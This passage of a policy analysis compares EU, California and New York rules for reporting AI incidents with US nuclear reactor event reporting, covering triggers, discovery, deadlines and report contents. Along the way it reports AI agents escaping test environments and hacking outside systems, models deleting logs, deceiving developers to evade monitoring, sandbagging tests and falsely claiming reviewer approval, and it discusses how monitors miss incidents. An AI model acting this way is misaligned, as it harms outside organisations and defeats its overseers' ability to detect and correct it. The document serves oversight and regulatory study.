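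An incident can be reportable before its cause is certain. *Article 73*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, says the provider of a high-risk system must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the chapter of the voluntary European code that deals with serious incidents, similarly covers cases where a developer suspects a link "with reasonable likelihood".

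In both texts, the likelihood is about what caused a harm that has already occurred. By contrast, the operator of Wolf Creek called the NRC about its emergency generators under the "could have prevented" trigger, even though no earthquake had occurred. A European developer that discovers its model could have caused a death, but did not, has no serious incident to report under the four harms.

### From AI systems to AI models

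Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. But Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as something that happens to an AI *system*. A system is a product built around a trained model, such as a chatbot or a hospital's triage software, and the company that trained the model may have had nothing to do with the product.

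Read literally, the two articles do not fit together. One could argue that a model on its own never has a serious incident, so Article 55 would cover almost nothing. One could also argue that the model's provider must report every serious incident in every product that contains its model, even those caused by somebody else's software.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) takes a position between these two readings by replacing "system" with "model" in the definition. The provider must therefore report an incident or malfunction of the model itself that directly or indirectly leads to one of the four harms. For example, the provider must report a failure of a hospital's triage software if it happens because the model produces a made-up drug dose, but not if it happens because the software's own database is corrupt.

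The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that prefers a narrower reading would have to be ready to defend it in court.

### Cybersecurity breaches and stolen weights

In the same guidelines, the AI Office considers that the duty to report also covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, which are not among the four harms. These breaches include theft of the model's weights, the numerical values learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

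The Commission bases this addition on two other parts of Article 55, which require providers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect their models against attack. It argues that a breach may show that the provider has failed in one of these duties. That is a sensible reason to want a report, but it is not an interpretation of "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines by its consequences. A developer whose model weights were stolen without any known harm could therefore reasonably argue that the Act itself did not require it to report the theft.

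Signatories of the Code have less room for that argument. The Code's Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for four groups of events, one of which is "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". The bracketed "self" covers a model that copies its own weights out of the company. The glossary defines exfiltration widely enough to include access to weights in secure storage by the model itself or by an unauthorised person, even if nothing is taken.

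The word "cyberattacks" means slightly different things in the two documents. In the guidelines, it refers to breaches related to the model or its infrastructure, which most naturally means attacks on the developer. The Code requires a report when the involvement of the developer's model led to a breach, and its wording doesn't limit the breach to the developer's own computers. A model that broke into another company's network would therefore fit the Code's wording more easily than the guidelines'.

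Neither document explains when a breach is serious. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the Act is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

The Code also defines near misses and deception, but neither is a trigger for reporting. A near miss is "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Signatories must include data on near misses in a serious-incident report if the two appear to be connected. The glossary's definition of deception includes a model that detects a test and deliberately underperforms. Under the Code, developers address this behaviour in their risk assessments.

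### Models that are still in development

Many of the events that worry safety researchers happen inside the developer's company, during training or testing. Whether the European reporting duty covers these events depends on when a model becomes subject to the AI Act.

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the main pre-training run, the long first stage in which the model learns from a large body of data, and to include all later development by the same provider. Signatories of the Code commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". On this reading, a breach during training is reportable even if the model is months from release.

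However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. If a developer tests a model and later sells it in Europe, the Act seems to cover that model throughout, including during testing. The Act may not cover a research model that the developer never releases, although that model could be more capable than anything the company sells.

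Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an EU investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. It also reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53 does not start from a general list of harms. It defines four types of critical safety incident, and a developer must report an event that fits any one of them:

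| Type of incident | What must have happened | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering or theft | Someone gained unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changed them or took them | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk" materialised | Harm resulting from that risk |
| Loss of control | The developer lost control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceived its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | None, but the event must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

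Two of the four depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

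The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in similar form, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from harm caused in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

The thresholds vary widely. A single injury makes an incident reportable if it results from a theft of weights or a loss of control, while the catastrophe category is meant for events on the scale of a major industrial disaster. Many ordinary harms fall into neither category. If a model gives a patient fatal medical advice, its provider may have to report the death in Europe, but not in California unless the death resulted from tampering, theft or a loss of control.

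California's legislators narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident while they were considering the bill. A California State Assembly analysis lists an amendment that reduced certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Theft of a model's weights now counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the state, the developer would not have to file an incident report with California until someone was hurt and the developer knew that the stolen copy was responsible.

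Deception is the only one of the four types that does not require any harm, but it has several conditions. The model must have used "deceptive techniques", which SB 53 does not define, against the developer and not just a customer, and it must have done so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. If a model leaves its test environment through an unsecured network connection without trying to hide it, the developer may have lost control, but there has been no deception, so the incident is reportable only if it causes an injury.

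The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If a company tests whether its model will tamper with its activity logs, and the model does, that result is exempt from reporting. The exemption does not apply if the model alters its logs while writing software for the company's staff. On the plain wording, it also does not apply if the model alters them during a test of its hacking skills, because that test was not designed to elicit deception. The NRC has a similar rule for safety systems that start during tests. An operator can leave out of its reports only the starts expected under its procedure.

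Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is the hardest condition to apply. The developer has to decide whether one episode of, say, altered logs has made an event that kills more than 50 people materially more likely, and the statute gives no baseline for comparison. Two careful companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same logs. A company that wants to avoid reporting could also argue that it caught the deception, so its monitoring works and the risk has not increased.

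A dangerous capability that a developer finds in testing is not in itself a critical safety incident, but the state may still learn of it through a risk assessment. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records that the Office of Emergency Services must set up mechanisms for receiving assessments of catastrophic risk as well as incident reports. Large developers use the mechanism for assessments to send the office summaries of how they assessed the risks from using their models internally.

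### New York's first definition and its replacement

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 made a broader range of events reportable. It defined "safety incident" to include any known case of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused in specified ways. The definition also covered events that had not yet harmed anyone if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (quoted by the law firm Willkie, 2025).

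Four kinds of event could meet that test:

- a frontier model acting autonomously in a way that no user had requested
- theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of a technical or administrative control
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

Of all the provisions in these laws, the item on failed controls came closest to the reactor rules. A developer whose monitoring had failed for a week might have had to report it even if the model had behaved perfectly, just as a reactor operator must report the loss of a safety function that nobody has needed. The developer would still have had to find that the failure demonstrated an increased risk, so an outage during routine office work might not have qualified.

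Governor Kathy Hochul did not want to sign this version and opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to California's law, but legislators won back some stronger provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill in the state Senate, and his colleagues secured a separate enforcement office (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). The final law also kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*), but neither provision widened the range of reportable events.

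The 2026 amendment, described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, completed the change by adopting California's term, "critical safety incident", and a definition that follows California's. A catastrophe now requires more than 50 casualties rather than 100, which slightly widens the duty to report. But the theft of model weights is now reportable only if it leads to death or injury, and the failure of a control no longer triggers the duty on its own.

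New York's reporting duty applies even if the model was only used internally. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk-management information, every incident report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. California's law requires the same information. Both state laws are clearer on this point than the European one, since neither makes reporting depend on whether the model has gone on sale.

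The Illinois law does not add a materially different trigger.

### How the laws treat six kinds of event

The table applies each definition to six kinds of event. The European column is for a developer that has signed the Code and accepts the Commission's reading of Article 55. For comparison, the last column shows New York's original definition, which never took effect.

| Event | EU AI Act and Code | California; New York as amended | New York as first passed |
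|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Yes, if it is one of the four harms | Only for a catastrophe, or for death or injury after tampering, theft or loss of control | Yes, if it is critical harm; lesser harm only with evidence of increased risk |
| Weights stolen, no harm | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | No | Yes, with evidence of increased risk |
| Loss of control, no harm | Only if it involves a serious cybersecurity breach | Only if the model deceived its developer and catastrophic risk materially increased | Yes, if the event is on the list and there is evidence of increased risk |
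| Failed safeguard, no harm | Only if it leads to a serious cybersecurity breach | Only if the model defeated it by deception and catastrophic risk materially increased | Yes, if the failure is critical and there is evidence of increased risk |
| Breach of the developer's own safety framework | Not in itself | Not in itself | Not in itself |
| Dangerous capability found in testing | Not as an incident; the Code has a separate model report | Not as an incident; California also receives summaries of some risk assessments | Not in itself |

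None of the laws treats a developer's breach of its own framework as an incident, whereas a reactor operator must report operating the plant in a way that its technical specifications prohibit. An AI company could therefore release a model that its own rules required it to hold back, without having to file an incident report. The company might face other legal consequences, but a regulator would have to learn of the breach some other way.

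The other large gap is safeguards that fail without deception. For example, a software update might disable the filter that stops a model from helping with biological weapons, and nobody might notice for ten days. If no user exploited the failure, neither the European nor the Californian definition clearly covers it. If someone did exploit it and caused one of the four harms, a European report would have to describe the failed safeguard as part of the cause.

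### Whether harm should be the trigger

In its draft on Article 73, the European Commission defends a high reporting threshold. It argues that the focus on serious incidents has "an important filtering function", because authorities would otherwise receive information that requires no action. AI systems make errors constantly and at great scale. If every unexpected output were reportable, a regulator with a small staff could easily miss important reports.

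The NRC's early experience supports part of this argument. In 1983 the agency cut the triggers that produced useless calls from its first list, but it kept many triggers for events that hurt nobody. The revision shows that a list needs pruning, but not that harm is the right criterion for deciding what to cut.

Harm is also easier for outsiders to verify. A death or a ruined building leaves evidence that does not belong to the developer, and a court can establish whether it happened. Whether risk has increased is a matter of opinion, and the developer that must decide has reasons to find that it hasn't. California's legislature and Governor Hochul both ended up with definitions based mainly on harm. Route Fifty attributes California's changes to pressure from wealthy AI developers, so lobbying may explain the narrower text as much as any view about clarity does.

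In practice, the harm-based definitions are less clear than this suggests. The Commission takes several pages to explain "serious" and "irreversible", and still leaves much to judgement. Causation is even harder to establish. If thieves use a stolen model to design a cyberattack, the developer may never learn that its model was involved. California's definition would therefore require reports only of thefts whose consequences the developer could trace, which would be hardest when the thief was skilful.

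The main objection to making reporting depend on harm is that engineers may lose chances to learn. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting: If We're Lucky*, the legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI company. They warn that future incidents may not be reportable. The damage a model does after escaping depends partly on chance. If the next one reaches an empty server, there may be no harm to report, even though containment failed in the same way and engineers could learn just as much from it.

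A harm-based trigger works tolerably well as the "early warning system" that the Commission wants when harms are frequent and minor, such as faulty credit scores, because regulators can learn from the first cases and prevent later ones. But for a catastrophe that kills more than 50 people, the first report would arrive after the deaths. Gounardes and his fellow legislators tried to avoid this in the original RAISE Act by accepting evidence of increased risk in place of harm.

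EU law already has broader reporting triggers in related fields. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, operators of essential services must report incidents capable of causing severe operational disruption, even if no disruption occurs. The directive on the resilience of critical entities covers incidents that could significantly disrupt essential services. A power company may therefore have to report a failure in its control software that could have caused a blackout, while the developer of the AI model inside that software does not have to report it because it caused none of the four harms.

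The original New York definition left the developer to judge whether the risk had increased, and California's deception trigger has the same weakness. The European rule on weights largely avoids this problem, because the developer can establish from its own records whether someone gained unauthorised access to the weights, without waiting for an injury or estimating the chance of a disaster. The developer still has to decide whether the breach was serious, but that is a much narrower question than whether the episode has made mass casualties more likely.

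## How an event is discovered and when the clock starts

People can report only the events they notice. An AI developer, for example, can learn from its records that someone has stolen its model only if it keeps those records and somebody reads them. Reactor operators must test their equipment on a schedule, and NRC inspectors check their work, while AI developers mostly decide for themselves how hard to look for incidents.

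### How operators find faults in a reactor

Some events are obvious at once. When San Onofre's Unit 3 lost its outside power in 2002, the reactor shut down automatically and the crew knew within seconds. Faults in idle equipment are harder to find, because an emergency generator that cannot start shows no sign of the fault while the grid supplies power. The technical specifications therefore require operators to test such equipment at fixed intervals.

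A failed test does not show when the equipment stopped working. NRC staff presume that the fault began at the time of the test unless firm evidence shows that it began earlier. Maintenance records can provide that evidence, as they did for a standby component that was assembled wrongly 30 days before its test.

Tests can also miss an error in the design. If the original calculation understated how much water a pump must deliver, the pump can pass every test and still deliver too little water in an accident. Engineers find these errors by reviewing old calculations and drawings, sometimes decades after the plant opened. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* apply the ordinary reporting rules to errors found in these reviews. Operators must assess a suspected error as they would any other potentially reportable problem, even before anyone has confirmed it.

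NRC inspectors check plants independently of the operator. At least two resident inspectors work at each operating plant, and specialist teams visit from regional offices. An NRC rule requires operators to state in their written reports how they discovered each failure, so the agency can see which methods are finding problems.

### The cut in inspection hours

In February 2026 NRC staff proposed the largest change to the inspection programme since it began in 2000. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, wrote that it would cut direct inspection hours by 38 per cent. A typical two-reactor site then received 2,012 hours of inspection a year, down from about 2,165 in 2000. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) gave a slightly different starting figure, reporting that hours would fall from 2,018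 to 1,245.

The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March, with changes set out in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). The 38 per cent also includes savings made in 2025 and cuts to security inspections, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

The staff based their case on the industry's record. Accident precursors had fallen by about 60 per cent over 25 years. The average rate of sudden reactor shutdowns since 2020 was roughly half that of the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The yearly average of inspection findings and performance indicators above the lowest level of significance had been about 70 per cent lower since 2015 than between 2000 and 2014.

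The shutdown figures are the strongest part of this evidence because, unlike inspection findings, they do not depend on how much inspection is done. Planned inspection hours had fallen by only about 7 per cent since 2000, so less inspection probably does not explain the decline in findings. From now on, a further decline will be harder to interpret, because it could mean safer plants or fewer inspections.

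The commissioners cut engineering inspections further than their staff had proposed. The staff wanted to reduce them from 280 hours a year to 175, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The commissioners accepted the 175-hour inspection but ordered it every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year by Obadina and Siwy's calculation in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. The NRC (2026) issued the new procedure on 1 May.

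The commissioners were more cautious about the inspections of how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems. These inspections had produced more findings than any other procedure. The staff wanted to end the separate team visit, but the commissioners kept it, reducing the team from four inspectors to two and scheduling visits every three years instead of every two.

The NRC is keeping its resident inspectors, so it will still have a daily presence at every plant. The reduction in inspection hours falls more heavily on visiting specialists, including the engineers best placed to notice an old design error, so the NRC will rely more on operators to find such errors. The agency will review the new engineering inspections after 24 months, and its staff may add hours again if safety performance declines significantly.

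### How developers find out about AI incidents

Few AI incidents are as obvious as a reactor shutdown. A model breaking into another company's network may look to its developer as if it is doing its job. Developers often have to search their logs to find incidents. These logs include transcripts of what a model read, wrote and did.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in this way and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff found the omission, and then a fourth case, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

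Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider later search. A first scan checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Stored transcripts therefore let a developer look for a problem that nobody had thought to watch for at the time. But the result depended on what the first scan could detect and on Claude's judgement of other Claude models' behaviour.

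Automated monitors do similar work continuously. Some block a suspicious action before it takes effect, and others review the record afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers both kinds, along with tests of the company's monitoring and its limitations. The company also disclosed an instance of agents running unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources, which thezvi covers in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

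The best outside evidence on how far to rely on such monitoring is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

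METR did not test the monitors. It described its review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR said that the company made no redactions and that METR's conclusions did not change. The review covers one developer and does not measure how many incidents the monitoring misses. Still, it gives a regulator good reason not to treat a developer's public description of its monitoring as proof that few incidents go unnoticed.

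METR's access has since improved. On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The arrangement resembles the NRC's resident inspector program, but Anthropic invited METR in and no law requires it to continue.

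Staff may notice odd behaviour in their daily work, and outsiders may find an incident before the developer does. Outside testers find some cases, such as one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported after testing Claude Mythos 5. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In about 2 per cent of sessions, agents made severe attempts to evade monitoring, and in about 2 per cent they severely misrepresented their success. Some falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. Few of these sessions would meet a legal reporting trigger, but they show that outsiders with access to transcripts can find behaviour that a developer would want to know about.

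Customers and victims usually see only the harm. A company whose network has been hacked may find the intruder's traces without knowing that an AI model was involved, let alone whose model it was.

### Which kinds of looking the laws require

None of the AI reporting laws specifies a particular monitor for frontier models, how many transcripts a developer must review, or how long it must keep them. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents, so a provider that made no attempt to find any would be in breach. Under the European Code of Practice, signatories look for incidents in outside sources such as media reports and incident databases, and give customers and other outsiders a way to report problems.

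California lets a large developer choose how it identifies critical safety incidents, but requires it to describe the method in its safety framework and follow it. Smaller frontier developers must also report these incidents, but they need no framework, so the law does not require them to look for any.

California does more to encourage people to come forward. Large developers must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and the law protects those staff from retaliation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside evaluation companies get no such protection, although they may be the first to see a dangerous result. Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the state. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, according to the text of the law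 published by Counsel Stack.

California and New York require incident reports even for models used only internally, which the European duty may not cover. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that large developers must send California summaries of the risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The state can learn of a risk from these summaries before an incident happens, but only if the developer has assessed that risk.

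### The deadlines compared

| Rule | What the developer or operator must report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.72(a) | Declared emergency | Straight after telling state or local agencies, and within 1 hour | The declaration |
| 50.72(b)(1) | Emergency departure from the technical specifications | 1 hour | Occurrence |
| 50.72(b)(2) | More urgent events, such as most sudden shutdowns | 4 hours | Occurrence |
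| 50.72(b)(3) | Less urgent events, such as a seriously degraded barrier | 8 hours | Occurrence |
| 10 CFR 50.73 | Written report | 60 days | Discovery |
| EU Code, initial report | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness that the model was involved |
| EU Code, initial report | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Awareness that the model was involved |
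| EU Code, initial report | Death | 10 days | Awareness that the model was involved |
| EU Code, initial report | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Awareness that the model was involved |
| EU Code, interim report | Update on an unresolved incident | At least every 4 weeks | The initial report |
| EU Code, final report | Full account | 60 days | Resolution of the incident |
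| California, SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery |
| California, SB 53 | Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery of that risk |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Learning of the incident, or of facts that establish a reasonable belief that it happened |

The reactor deadlines for telephone calls are much shorter than any of the AI deadlines, and they are outer limits. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the operator to call "as soon as practical", and the NRC's guidelines warn against automatically waiting until the time has almost run out. The guidelines allow some flexibility, because making the call must not interfere with running the plant safely.

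California's 24-hour report goes to whichever authority is appropriate to the danger, such as the police, which may not be the Office of Emergency Services. The developer must still report to that office within 15 days. It may amend that report if it learns more, but California law, unlike the European Code, does not require updates or a final account.

The European deadlines start when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. If a developer reads in the news that hackers have stolen a hospital's records, its five-day deadline starts only when it learns that the hackers used its model. A developer that finds an incident in its own transcripts will usually learn of the incident and its model's involvement at the same time.

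If the clock literally started when an event occurred, operators could not make some calls on time. The nozzles at Davis-Besse had cracked long before the ultrasonic test, but the operator called about two hours after its engineers had the results. The guidelines partly solve this by letting operators use the date of discovery if the event was already over when they found it. Counting from occurrence works best for events that the control room notices immediately, such as a reactor shutdown.

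The reactor rules exclude events that happened more than three years before they were discovered. California's law has no such cut-off, so a developer that found an old incident by searching its archives could not dismiss it just because of its age.

### When a suspicion counts as a discovery

People often notice that something is wrong before they know what it is. For reactors, the NRC guidelines generally count that first observation as the moment of discovery. If a technician sees a problem and an engineer reviews it later, the 60 days start when the technician saw it, so a delay in the review does not extend the deadline.

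The guidelines allow for the fact that an existing but previously unrecognised condition may need analysis before the operator can tell whether it is reportable. The pace of the analysis must suit the safety significance of the problem. The operator must act, and report if necessary, once it no longer has a reasonable expectation that the equipment would work or once significant doubts arise.

Suppose a developer's monitor flags a transcript on 1 March. An analyst opens it on 3 March and sees that a coding agent appears to have broken into another company's server and deleted the log entries that would have revealed it. The analyst passes it to the security team, which confirms the break-in on 17 March. Assume the event meets each law's trigger.

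Under the NRC's approach, the developer discovered the incident on 3 March. California's 15 days would then end on 18 March, the day after the team finished its review. But SB 53 does not define "discovering", so the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 17 March, which would move the deadline to 1 April. New York's wording makes this harder to argue. If the transcript was clear enough on 3 March to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the report was due on 6 March. A European signatory that became aware of its model's involvement on 3 March would have until 8 March to send its initial report.

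Starting the clock on 1 March would make little sense, because automated monitors flag huge numbers of harmless transcripts. Anthropic's first scan alone produced 9.2 million. A flag that means only "this transcript contains a web address" is a reason to look, much like an instrument reading that is slightly off. The answer is less clear when no person has seen the problem but a second AI model, part of the AI company's own system, has read the transcript and written that the agent broke into a real company's server. None of the laws settles whether the AI company then knows.

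The NRC's rule is also little help if the analyst never opens the transcript. A technician will eventually find a faulty pump because the plant's licence requires it to be tested by a set date. No AI law sets a deadline for reading a flagged transcript, so it could stay in the queue for months without starting any clock that depends on a person's knowledge.

### Whether the rules reward a developer for not looking

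If a developer's duty to report an incident begins only when it learns of the incident, it can file fewer reports by monitoring less. Imagine two companies whose models each cause ten reportable incidents a year. The first monitors carefully, finds eight and reports them all. The second spends less on monitoring, and finds and reports only one. The first company would look eight times as dangerous to anyone who compared the totals.

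Companies have other reasons to look for incidents. An undetected fault can damage their own systems or drive away customers, and a developer is worse off if a victim exposes an incident first. Anthropic extended its search to 481 million transcripts although no AI reporting law required a search on that scale. But by then it had already disclosed three incidents and knew that its first search had missed one. The incentive not to look will matter most to a company that has had no such warning and is deciding whether to pay for better monitoring.

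New York's "reasonable belief" standard reduces the incentive to overlook incidents, because a developer with clear evidence of one cannot avoid the deadline by declining to conclude that it happened. The NRC likewise holds that operators cannot avoid reporting important information by never "finding" it significant. But both rules apply to information the company already has, and a developer that deleted its transcripts after a day would have much less of it.

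The more direct remedy is to require companies to look for problems. A nuclear operator that skips a scheduled test has breached its technical specifications, whatever the test would have shown. Even when it doesn't have to report the late test, it cannot lawfully avoid finding a fault by leaving equipment untested. An equivalent AI rule could require developers to keep transcripts for a fixed period and review flagged ones within a set number of days, so that failing to review them on time would be a violation whatever they contained.

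Such a rule would remove the reward for no monitoring, but a developer could still benefit from poor monitoring by setting its monitor to flag very little and reviewing every flag on time. The regulator would also need to know how much the monitor misses. One way to measure this is to plant transcripts of known misbehaviour and count how many the monitor catches. Anthropic already evaluates its monitoring, so some measurement is practical, but none of the laws requires developers to report a detection rate.

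Compulsory monitoring would also reduce privacy. Some business customers use AI services on the condition that the developer does not keep their transcripts, and a duty to store and review them would end those arrangements. The case for required monitoring is strongest for models the developer uses internally, because the privacy objection is much weaker where the developer controls the work, and because the agents may have access to its most sensitive systems.

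A regulator can also be more lenient about problems that operators find themselves. The NRC did this early in 2026 for "White" findings, those of low to moderate safety significance. If a plant identifies such a problem itself, the finding no longer counts in the table the agency uses to decide how much extra oversight the plant needs, though inspectors still follow it up. Morgan Lewis describes the change as an incentive for operators to find these problems. But a plant that keeps finding White problems may no longer attract the closer oversight it needs. The incentive also works best when operators expect inspectors to find whatever they miss, and the NRC has just cut inspection hours.

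## What the reports contain, who reads them and what is learned

Even a report filed on time cannot help engineers elsewhere prevent a repeat if it leaves out the information they need. The NRC therefore prescribes in detail what a licensee event report must contain. The AI laws prescribe less, and they keep the reports from most of the people who could learn from them.

### The contents of a licensee event report

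The NRC rule requires the operator to write a narrative that makes the whole event clear to "knowledgeable readers conversant with the design of commercial nuclear power plants" who do not know the plant in question.

An account of a pump failure at Cooper Nuclear Station in Nebraska shows the kind of detail involved. In July 2022 workers replaced a pump that supplies water for removing heat from the reactor. When staff ran it in August, a bearing overheated after about six hours and set off an alarm in the control room. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the causes. Someone had overtightened a nut during the replacement, which damaged one bearing, and a badly made drain slot let oil leak from another. The plant's work instructions had left out the manufacturer's directions for installing the bearing. An engineer at another plant with the same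 kind of pump could check their own plant's instructions the day they read this.

For each failed component, the operator must give the cause if known, the way it failed, the effect, the manufacturer and the model number. If a person made a mistake, the report must discuss the circumstances. The operator must also label each component and system with a code from the Energy Industry Identification System, which an engineering standard defined in 1983. Plants have their own names for their equipment, but the codes let an analyst find every failure of one kind of valve across the industry.

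In the report, the operator must also assess how serious the event was and state which other equipment could have done the same job. A pump failure matters much less if three other pumps were ready to run than if none were.

The operator then describes what it will do to make similar events less likely, and lists earlier similar events it knows of at the same plant. A long list suggests that previous repairs did not deal with the cause. The report ends with the name and telephone number of someone who can answer questions. If an event is unusually complex or significant, the Commission can demand more information in writing.

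### What the AI laws require in a report

The European requirements come closest to these. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice lists nine items, seven of which belong in the initial report. The other two, a root cause analysis and any related patterns the developer has noticed, can follow later. New York requires the same four items as California, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and IRMI's account of the RAISE Act.

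| Content | Licensee event report | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Narrative that outside engineers can follow | Chain of events, with start and end dates | Date and "a short and plain statement" |
| Cause | Cause of each failure or error, if known | Root cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs | Not required |
| What failed | Each component, with standard codes, maker and model number | The AI model involved, and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around | Not required |
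| How staff found it | Required for each failure | Not required | Not required |
| Safeguards still working | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Consequences | Assessment of safety consequences and implications | The harm and who suffered it | Only as far as needed to explain why the incident qualifies |
| Response | Corrective action, including steps to prevent a repeat | What the developer has done or will do, and what it recommends to authorities | Not required |
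| Related events | Earlier similar events at the same plant | Patterns found in monitoring, such as data on near misses | Not required |
| Internal use of the model | Does not apply | Not required | Required |

A developer could satisfy California's list in a few lines. In the invented case of the coding agent that broke into another company's server and deleted the evidence from its own logs, the developer would give the date, state that the model deceived the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, describe the break-in in a sentence or two, and say whether the agent was doing internal work. The developer would not have to explain how the agent could delete its own logs, which is what another developer would most want to know.

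A short first report is reasonable, as with the NRC's telephone calls, but California requires no second one, and SB 53's incident-reporting section does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand more detail. New York's law lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services write its own rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. If the office's powers extend to the contents of reports, it could ask for causes and corrective action without a new statute.

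The European list has some strengths that the reactor rule lacks. Developers must suggest what the authorities should do, which is useful when an incident may already be spreading through other companies' products. They must also keep their records for at least five years. Signatories to the Code agree to keep track of relevant information beforehand, because the evidence is often scattered and a company may have overwritten it by the time anyone notices an incident.

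Its main weakness is that a developer does not have to say which safeguards were still working. Suppose a user gets past the filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. The lapse was minor if a separate monitor would have cut the conversation off a minute later, but close to a disaster if no other safeguard would have stopped the user. The developer would have to describe the failed filter in both cases, but it could leave out the monitor.

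The Commission has turned the Code's list into a form, published on 4 November 2025 according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, says one would expect the form to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, an official comparing several reports could mistake a company's early guess for its considered conclusion.

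### Who can read the reports

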